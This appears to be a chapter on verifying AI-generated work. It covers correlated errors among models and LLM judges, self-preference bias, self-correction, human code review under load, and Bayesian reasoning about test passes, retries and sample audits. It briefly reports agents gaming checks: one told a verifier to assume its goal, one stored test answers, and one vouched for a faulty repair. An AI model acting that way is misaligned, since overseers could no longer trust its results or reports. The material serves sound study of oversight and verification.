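
The launch program is only one problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt, and the researchers discarded any solution that failed one of three basic tests. They then compared the remaining solutions in pairs. If two programs fail $F_1$ and $F_2$ of the same $T$ tests, and the failures are unrelated, the expected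 number of tests that both fail is

$$\frac{F_1F_2}{T}.$$

Take two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests. The first program fails a tenth of the tests, so by chance it should fail a tenth of the second program's 10, which is one. Suppose they actually share six failures. In the earlier formula, $p$ is 0.1 and the share that both fail is 0.06, so

$$0.06 = 0.01 + 0.09\,r,$$

and $r$ is about 0.56. Someone who compared the two programs' outputs would be sure to notice only four of the first program's 10 failures, instead of the nine to expect under independence. The other six would show up only if the programs gave different wrong answers.

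On ordinary inputs, an average of 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than would be expected by chance. Some of the overlap must come from hard tests that many programs fail, but knowing that doesn't help a person who relies on the comparison.

Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes and scored how much they improved on single programs. A score of 1 would mean the improvement was as large as it would be if the programs failed independently, and 0 would mean no improvement.

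| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From a single model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| In a single language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| From a single style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Votes that mixed models scored 0.44, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored higher, at 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no mixture was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98 on the researchers' measure of reliability, and its best pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

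The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found common causes behind failures that looked different. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used totals such as the grid's dimensions, instead of its layout, to determine which values were connected. The study left out the largest models and kept only problems of medium difficulty, so its exact figures may not apply to other work.

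### The same wrong answer

Comparing two programs' outputs can expose errors when both fail the same test in different ways, but not when they give the same wrong output. With multiple-choice questions, researchers can count how often two models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options.

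In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what a panel of nine checkers is worth. The models came from seven families and judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the oracle. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

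$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the effective number of independent judges above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The panel scored 72.0%, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best model beat the panel. That comparison is a little unfair to the panel, since Kohli needed the answer key to identify the best model.

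Forecasting errors overlap even more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs of checkers don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Three checkers could each miss half the faults, with no correlation between any two, and all miss the same quarter. With the same miss rates and correlations, there could also be no fault that all three miss. For this reason, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) recommends counting joint failures directly. For 5.2% of the problems in one mathematics set, every model was wrong. In a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, there was no question that all 52 models got wrong.

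### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, even if they come from different companies and have different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. If this trend continues, models will become less useful for catching each other's remaining errors as they improve.

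Other results suggest the opposite. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, although several programs by one strong model still tended to fail together. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models' errors had a correlation of 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 in a much weaker group.

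The two results probably conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. An accurate model gets few wrong, and those few are likely to include questions with a very tempting wrong option. They may also include questions where the answer key is mistaken and two models counted as sharing an error are both right. Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same tests, and the weaker models shared simple mistakes that the strongest avoided, such as using methods too slow to finish in time. Neither result can safely be applied to a new pair of models on a new kind of work.

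### Favouring one's own work

A model that checks its own output might also rate it too highly. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other models' ratings of the same answers. On one set of questions, the self-ratings ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than the other models' ratings.

When a model rates its own answers, bias is hard to tell from good judgment, because a model that writes better answers than its rivals ought to give itself higher scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared each model's ratings of its own answers with a separate measure of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that apparent favouritism can also arise because a model that cannot answer a question may prefer a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote that answer. Once the paper allowed for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained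 statistically significant.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list, so the judges had no prose of their own to recognise. When they didn't know who had made a selection, the judges didn't favour their own, and if anything slightly disfavoured them. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

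A simple precaution is not to tell the checker who did the work, but this won't prevent shared errors, which can look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues graded models against the answers of another model, the judge. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

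### Asking the producer to look again

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the model that produced the work to reconsider it. Researchers call this *intrinsic* self-correction if the model gets no new information, such as a test result or a source, before it tries again. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jie Huang and others that models often fail to correct their own reasoning this way.

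A model that revises its own answers can correct wrong ones, but it can also make right ones wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes earlier work that measures these two effects separately. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. If revising corrects a quarter of the 20 wrong answers and makes a tenth of the 80 right ones wrong, the model gains five right answers and loses eight, leaving 77.

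Later evidence is more mixed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), models tended to gain more from revising on tasks that needed more reasoning and had answers that were easier to verify. On tasks that needed little reasoning and had answers that were hard to verify, such as recommending a film, revising barely helped or made the answers worse. This makes sense because a model that has solved an equation can check its own answer by putting it back into the equation, as Riley did in the exam, while rereading a film recommendation gives it no comparable check.

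A model's first answer can also mislead it when it checks its own work. According to *Pigeonholing* (2026), errors left in a conversation can lead a model to make more mistakes, even on questions it would otherwise have answered confidently. An agent that runs its program and reads the error message has a better check, because the message comes from outside the model.

### Choosing a checker

Choosing a checker from a different model family may do little to prevent both models from accepting the same false statement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared the errors that 15 open models from five families made when judging whether statements were true. The researchers used a simple trained classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity, rather than asking the model for a verdict. The average correlation between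 errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families. With another type of classifier, it was 8.4% within a family and 8.9% across families.

The general version of the joint-miss formula helps to explain this. If the checkers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, both miss

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

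The miss rates affect both terms, while the correlation affects only the second. Suppose the first checker misses 20% of faults. One candidate for the second checker misses 10% and has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, and another misses 30% and has a correlation of 0.2. Together with the first checker, the 10% candidate leaves 8% of faults undetected and the 30% candidate leaves nearly 10%. The more similar checker is the better choice here because it is more accurate.

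A weaker model may not be a better checker just because another company made it. In Sion and April's experiment, GPT-5.5 detected no more faults than the builder's own tests, and all four reviewers on Zietsman's panel missed a rule about medical codes. But when two models are equally accurate, the one that differs from the builder is usually the better checker. All twelve models that Nogueira and colleagues tested benefited more from voting with other models than with copies of themselves.

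There may be better ways to judge how much models differ than by which company made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their answers to everyday prompts compress together, since texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed as one file. They then chose groups of five models whose answers were least alike by this measure. In majority votes on unrelated questions, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, a modest reduction of about a tenth.

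Using the same model in a fresh context removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but not anything the model has learned wrongly. It is a reasonable choice when that model is clearly the most accurate one available, particularly if it works from the specification before it sees the work. *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, recommends changing both the context and the model. The reviewer can read the files but not edit them, and doesn't see the builder's diagnosis. If the two models disagree, they settle it by checking the evidence. In the slides' example, the reviewer complains that no test covers two customers with the same user number, the builder points to an existing test that fails on the old code, and the reviewer checks whether that claim is true.

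A check that uses no model avoids the mistakes that models share when they judge work. The line of Python that adds up the friends' shares gives the same result however plausible a wrong answer looks. Compilers, proof checkers, calculators and library catalogues have the same advantage, so it makes sense to use them first wherever a criterion allows it. If a model wrote the check, its expected results can still contain a misreading that the models share. Some criteria have no mechanical test, such as whether Osei's study supports a claim about libraries in general.

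Gorbett and colleagues suggest finding some shared errors without an answer key by asking each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models both do this, they share an error. The method can't detect the more worrying case in which both models accept only the false claim, because that looks the same as both accepting only the true one.

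People who check a lot of similar work can plant faults in it and measure how often two checkers miss the same ones. Suppose the current checker misses 10 of 50 planted faults. One candidate for a second checker also misses 10, and seven of them are the same, where chance predicts $10 \times 10/50 = 2$. Adding this candidate would catch three more faults. Another candidate misses 15, but only four of those are among the current checker's misses, so it would catch six more and be the better addition despite its worse score. Both candidates should also be tested on correct work, because if the work has to pass every checker, each new one adds its own false rejections.

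## What human readers add

The second checker can also be a person. Suppose the friends' agent delivers this version of the bill-splitter:

```python
def split(total, k):
    if k == 1:
        return [total]
    if k == 2:
        return [(total + 1) // 2, total // 2]
    if k == 3:
        return [(total + 2) // 3, (total + 1) // 3, total // 3]
    # ... and so on, up to k == 12
```

The code passes all 24,012 runs because the friends tested only parties of up to twelve. Anyone who reads the code can see that a party of thirteen gets no answer and that a new rule about the odd cents would mean rewriting a dozen lines, but the tests don't reveal either problem.

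### Changes that had passed the tests

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of what readers find in code that has passed its tests. It recruited four *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes a shared project accepts, from three of the projects that the benchmark SWE-bench Verified draws on. The maintainers judged 296 changes by five AI models without being told where each change came from. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

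The maintainers also judged 47 changes by human programmers that the projects really had merged, meaning made part of the program. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of

$$\frac{34}{68} = 50\%.$$

Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged.

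The adjustment is rough. It rests on only 47 human changes, so the 68% could easily be ten points too high or too low, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already in their projects, and accepted them more readily. But the maintainers' fussiness about details doesn't seem to explain the result. When METR also counted changes that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, about 85% of the human changes qualified, and the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

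The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written, for instance long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Tests are supposed to catch the first two kinds of problem, but they plausibly missed many, since Ma and colleagues found counterexamples for a quarter of the test-passing repairs by a later model. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

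METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, though both estimates are rough.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a maintainer commented on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, so the one-half figure may be well out of date.

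### Reviewing under load

METR paid its maintainers by the hour, but most reviewers have to fit reading around their own work. AI agents now give them more to read.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes, tasks and calendar entries. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. In the August version of the paper, firms that adopted agents submitted 23% more *pull requests* (changes proposed for review), but the number of tasks they finished did not rise significantly. Chen and Stratton attribute this to a bottleneck in review, where changes took longer, drew more comments and needed revision more often.

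A November revision covering 655 firms found that the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% and comments per change by 38.6%, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The revision also found a 13.7% rise in finished tasks, a borderline result. The August version had ruled out any rise above 12%, so the exact size of the effect is still unsettled.

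Woodruff, a programmer, had written two days earlier that most teams flooded with AI code end up approving it unread. He withdrew the claim after reading the revision, because reviews had become longer and bug reports per developer hadn't changed significantly. He now thinks the delay shows that reviewers are catching bad changes. That may well be right, but bug reports would also have stayed steady if the code was no worse to begin with, or if nobody has reported its faults yet. Woodruff adds that bug reports are a poor measure of serious failures, and that firms that pay for analysis of their engineering are probably more disciplined than most.

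He worries about what managers will do next. In the economists' simulation, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. A firm can speed up review by making changes smaller and tests better, or by approving more changes automatically. Time to approval falls either way, so a manager can't tell from it which the firm has done.

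*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that gains in coding shrink at the later stages that depend on people. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not increase.

Reviewers' own accounts are less reassuring than the work records. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it has an interest in making review look like a problem. 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, which adds almost nothing to the tests themselves. Only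 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system.

Some code gets no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks open-source AI projects from early 2024 to mid-2026. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly changed. For accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools, the rate fell below 30%. Changes with signs of AI use also got less review, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very busy accounts may explain it.

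### What readers miss

Readers can be unreliable even when they have time to check the work. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their projects had previously accepted. The specialists whom Huang and colleagues asked to check AI reports initially accepted many false claims.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and collected 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. In the survey, 35% said that at least half the time they review less thoroughly than they want to. Far more respondents said this had become more common since AI-assisted coding than said it had become rarer. More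 than half felt more drained by reviewing than before.

People and models also notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares 447 comments in which human reviewers suggested improvements to code quality with ChatGPT's reviews of the same 179 changes. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions the human reviewers had made. It also raised many points that they had not, and about 40% of those were meaningful. Some reviewers may have seen these problems and thought them too minor to mention, but a lack of comments is weak evidence that there is nothing to improve.

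Two readers who work separately can estimate how much they have both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second reader found 6 of the first reader's 12, which suggests a detection rate of about one half. If the second reader's 10 faults are half of the total, there are about

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

faults altogether. The readers have found 16 different ones, so about four remain. The estimate is usually too low, because some faults are easy for everyone and some are hard for everyone, which makes the overlap larger than chance would.

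Few organisations are likely to know how well their reviewers perform. In LeadDev's survey, 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks the faults that get past review and reach users, while 30% said it tracks how much AI it uses.

### Labels, explanations and verdicts

Readers can also change their judgment of the same work when told who wrote it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four real security flaws. AI models had written both repairs, and both compiled and passed the relevant tests. After each choice, the researchers told participants that a person had written one repair and an AI the other, then let them choose again. Most participants ignored the labels, but some switched to the repair labelled as human, and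 a few gave the label as their reason.

Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote the work, as METR did, prevents this. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed would object, because they look for different faults in AI-written code. One said that knowing AI wrote the code makes them ask whether the change should exist at all. But that is a good question about anyone's code, so it can go on the list of criteria, and reviewers won't need a label to prompt them to ask it.

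The participants in the security experiment also preferred repairs that came with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw. A clear explanation makes a good repair easier to check, but an agent can also write one for a repair that doesn't work. In Zietsman's experiments, for instance, Claude vouched for the swapped fuel reserves every time.

An AI reviewer's comments can mislead people in the same way. A developer told Newman and colleagues that some comments make no sense but look plausible, so people follow them and introduce new faults. In the survey, 46% of respondents said that after relying on AI, they worry at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Respondents reported helpful ways to deal with the other main problems of AI review, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but none for this one.

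AI output can slow down even readers who don't defer to it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which reviewers saw AI-written changes made in response to their comments. Reviews took longer because the reviewers felt they had to check the AI's changes as well. When Meta collapsed those changes so reviewers saw them only if they wanted to, the delay disappeared.

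Seeing an AI's reasons can also help. The specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues became much more accurate after reading AI checkers' verdicts and evidence, but they had given their own answers first.

### Judging before seeing the tool's verdict

The order of review matters because a second opinion is useful only where it differs from the first. Suppose that, out of 100 faults, an AI reviewer misses 20 and a person reading alone misses 40. If their misses are unrelated, 8 faults get past both. If the person looks only at what the AI has flagged, all 20 of the AI's misses remain, though the person may still usefully remove false alarms.

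A reader can keep the two judgments apart like this:

1. Read the need and the criteria, and decide what a wrong result would look like.
2. Read the work with the tool's findings hidden. Mark each criterion as met, not met or undecided, with a reason.
3. Open the tool's findings and test each one by running the input or looking up the source.
4. Change a mark only because of evidence that someone else could check.
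5. Keep both sets of marks, so that the team can see who found what.

The engineers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro worked in this order, but developers don't always like it. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), researchers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried two versions of an AI reviewer, one that gave its review at the start and one that waited for questions. Developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show that they found more faults that way, but it suggests that a reader new to a program may need help just to follow it. A compromise is to let the AI explain what the code does and where its parts are, but withhold its opinion on whether the code is right. The explanation can still be wrong, so the reader has to compare it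 with the code.

Nobody has time to read everything with equal care, and a computer can check that the bill-splitter's shares add up. Human reading is more useful for questions that tests can't settle, such as whether the program was the right thing to build and whether anyone will be able to change it later. Someone considering the first question might remember the friend who had only a salad.

Reviewers already seem to be moving in this direction. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, and 56% said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. Nearly half said authors had become unable to explain a change more often, while about a quarter said this had become less common. The two remedies respondents most often ranked among the most helpful were having authors review their own changes first and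 having them tell reviewers what a change is for. The researchers didn't measure whether either remedy leads to better decisions.

"Easy to maintain" is too vague to check, but parts of it can become criteria. For the bill-splitter, one criterion might be that a larger party needs no new code, and another that a new rule for the odd cents needs a change in only one place. The version with twelve cases fails both. For a larger program, a reader could check that a change doesn't duplicate something the program already has. More developers in the survey thought this problem had grown than thought it had shrunk.

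### Reading every line or inspecting the evidence

Organisations disagree about whether a person should review every change. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project that require human review throughout, for reasons of security and responsibility. They also quote an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

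Reading every line can catch problems that the criteria leave out. The friends didn't think of thirteen people, but a reader who hadn't thought of them either could still see that the code stops at twelve. Reading can also expose an agent that has tampered with the checks. Human review caught the agent that told Philipp's verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove, and Zhao and colleagues found the compiler that only stored its test answers when they examined programs by hand.

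Reading code also keeps people able to judge the next change. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, according to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. One developer told Newman and colleagues that they hesitate to automate reviewing because it is how they keep up with what is happening in the product. If people stop reading the code, eventually nobody will know it well enough to review it, including when something has gone wrong.

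Reviewers may do better to inspect the criteria and the evidence than to read all of the work, because someone who has to read every line of a very large change will skim it, and the record will still show that a person approved it. Nobody needed to read the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis to accept it, for example. The four conditions on the bill-splitter are short, and a reader can ask what range of inputs the tests covered and whether they caught planted faults. That reader would also have found the problem with thirteen people, because the evidence line shows that the runs stopped at twelve.

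But most programs have no short, exact statement like that theorem's, and many of their requirements exist only in the heads of the people who maintain them. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that the right approach depends on who is reviewing, and contrasts a lone developer whose program has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old program. The developer can write down nearly everything that matters about a new tool and test for it, but the team would miss a lot if it relied on its written criteria, so it has more reason to read the code.

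Teams can depend less on human readers by writing more down. About a fifth of respondents in the survey by Newman and colleagues ranked documenting unwritten knowledge of the code among their two most helpful measures. When a maintainer rejects a change for ignoring a convention, the team can add that convention to its criteria, and sometimes a program can check it from then on. But one developer warned that agents sometimes enforce old decisions more strictly than anyone intended.

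A person who reads only part of the work should record which part. Otherwise, whoever decides whether to accept the work can't tell if "approved" means the person studied every file or only the summary.

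## Deciding whether to accept the work

After the tests and readers have finished, someone has to accept the work or send it back. How much a pass should count depends on how good the check is and how often work of this kind is wrong to begin with.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong work and rejects 5% of right work. A team runs it on 1,000 submissions, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The check passes 760 of the right submissions (95%) and 20 of the wrong ones (10%). Of the 780 that pass, 2.6% are wrong.

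On harder tasks, the same check gives very different results:

| Right submissions, of 1,000 | Right ones that pass | Wrong ones that pass | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| 300 | 285 | 70 | 19.7% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99 | 91.2% |

In the last row, a tenth of the 990 wrong submissions far outnumbers the ten right ones, so nearly everything that passes is wrong.

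The general form of this calculation is *Bayes' rule*. Let $p$ be the share of submissions that are right, $t$ the share of right work that passes and $f$ the share of wrong work that passes. Then

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pt}.$$

The calculation is easier to do in one's head using odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by $t/f$, which here is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Odds of 4 to 1 become 38 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 9.5 to 99. Passing a second check of the same quality would multiply the odds by 9.5 again if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, and by less if both checks tend to miss the same faults. In the last row, just over half of the work that passed both checks would be wrong even if their mistakes were unrelated.

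Checkers vary a lot in this ratio. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the checkers that developers use in training models, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A pass from that model multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 2.5. Another checker accepted 2.0% of wrong answers, so its pass multiplies the odds by about 30, but it rejected 39.2% of right ones. Researchers had also deliberately corrupted the wrong answers it checked, which may have made them easier to spot than natural mistakes.

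The producer's record on similar tasks is usually the best source for the starting odds. A good record doesn't replace checking the latest work, but it does make work that passes the check more likely to be right. A team can also measure directly how often passing work turns out to be right. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test in 893 runs of a coding agent. Even when the agent had run the test file or module that the benchmark's hidden tests belong to, 28% of its repairs failed those hidden tests.

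There are real examples of the last row of the table. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a Google DeepMind research agent attempted 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. The agent's own verifier passed 212 answers, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them. They found fundamental flaws in 137. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those relied on a reading of the question that Erdős hadn't intended, often one that made it trivial. That left 13 answers, or 6.5% of the 200, that correctly addressed the intended question. A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 but kept the 50, because they met the specification as the agent had read it, even though they didn't meet the need.

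The verifier still saved the mathematicians from reading all 700 answers. When right work is this rare, a check is more useful as a filter for human readers than as a verdict. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many passes a person has to read for each right one. In the notation above, it is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)f}{pt},$$

or about 11 in the last row, compared with 100 without the check. They recommend first setting a low limit on false rejections, since each one may lose a discovery, and then rejecting as much wrong work as that limit allows.

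Their own method has two steps. The first searches a solution for possible errors, and the second judges whether each alleged error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. On one set of competition problems, with at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, this method caught 70% of the invalid ones, while a vote among repeated judgments by the same model caught 38%. These figures assume that the user already knows where to set the cut-off for rejection. For new work, the cut-off has to come from a sample with known answers.

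### Retrying until something passes

When work fails a check, the obvious response is to have the agent try again. Take 100 tasks on which each attempt has a 30% chance of being right. After one attempt, the check has accepted 28.5 right results and 7 wrong ones, and 64.5 tasks have nothing that passed. If the agent keeps trying on those until something passes, the false acceptances add up to

$$7\,(1 + 0.645 + 0.645^2 + \dots) = \frac{7}{1-0.645} \approx 20.$$

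The right results also rise, to about 80. Retrying helps here, but it can't push the share of right results above 80%, because that is the share of passing work that is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that this share is the limit for any number of attempts and any such check, as long as the attempts at a task are independent.

The sum assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent gets half of the tasks right 60% of the time and can't do the other half at all. The average is still 30%, and the first attempt gives the same totals as before, but the later ones don't:

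| Attempts allowed | Tasks all alike: right | Tasks all alike: wrong | Half impossible: right | Half impossible: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5 | 7 | 28.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 47 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| 5 | 71 | 18 | 46 | 24 |
| Until one passes | 80 | 20 | 47 | 53 |

Allowing the second agent more than five attempts adds less than one right result and about 30 wrong ones. By the fifth attempt, it has finished nearly all the tasks it can do, and on the rest it keeps submitting wrong work until some of it passes the check.

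*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) studied repeated sampling with up to 10,000 attempts per problem and warned that software tests accept some wrong programs and reject some right ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often wrong programs were accepted on short Python tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original tests to accept programs and a much larger set to find which accepted programs were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because later attempts went to harder tasks. When they counted a false acceptance as four times as bad as a right program was good, the best limit for all four models they plotted was five attempts or fewer. When the penalty for a false acceptance was high enough, the best limit was zero.

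They also found that a passing program was more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written it. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of the wrong programs by GPT-4o. These findings seem to conflict, but Bayes' rule shows how both can be true. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and right programs always pass. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, but only about 3% of the strong one's. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them, so a team that switches models should measure again how well its check catches mistakes.

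Repeating the check on the same work is similarly limited, because the faults that remain are the ones the check can't detect. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments rather than one made almost no difference on that set, though it helped by up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of science questions.

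Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models checks that must all pass. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each check catches 70% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. If the checks' mistakes were unrelated, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks, the figure would be 95.3%. Repeating the checks would not remove any faults that every check of that kind misses. These figures come from a mathematical model, not from real checkers.

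It also makes sense to limit the number of attempts in advance and to treat repeated failure as evidence that the task is too hard for this agent. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that the best way to divide a fixed number of attempts gives few or none to hopeless tasks. With a check that made no mistakes, using a related model's past results to choose what to retry raised the share of problems solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%, but the gain almost disappeared when the check accepted 5% of wrong answers.

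### Checking only a sample

Suppose the library has an agent write 3,000 catalogue entries. Nobody can check them all, so the staff pick 60 at random and find no errors. If 5% of the entries were wrong, the chance of a sample that clean would be

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046,$$

and it would be smaller still if more were wrong. The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For other sample sizes, a handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of items checked.

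Showing that an error rate is lower requires a much larger sample. According to the formula in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), 29 items without an error are enough to show that the rate is below 10%, but showing that it is below 1% takes 299. For a rate below 0.1%, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives 2,995.

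The 95% describes how rarely the method misleads people, not the probability that this particular catalogue is good. That probability also depends on how often such catalogues are bad, as does the value of a pass. The staff also have to fix the sample size before they start, because they need a different formula if they keep sampling until the results look good enough.

The sample also has to be random. Suppose the agent misread the format of some old records, so that every entry on one shelf in ten is wrong. Sixty entries drawn at random from the whole catalogue would almost certainly include some of them. But if the staff save walking by checking 20 entries on each of three random shelves, the chance of seeing no errors is $0.9^3$, or 73%, because they have sampled only three shelves. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, similarly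 warns that pages from one document or invoices from one supplier may not be independent. A sample of the entries that are easiest to look up, or that the agent suggests, is no more reliable.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) gives a real example of the danger. An AI code reviewer made 178 claims, and the scorer marked none of them wrong. The approximation would put the error rate below 1.7%. But the claims came from only eight cases, one of which dominated the total, and the paper warns against treating its own version of this figure as an upper limit.

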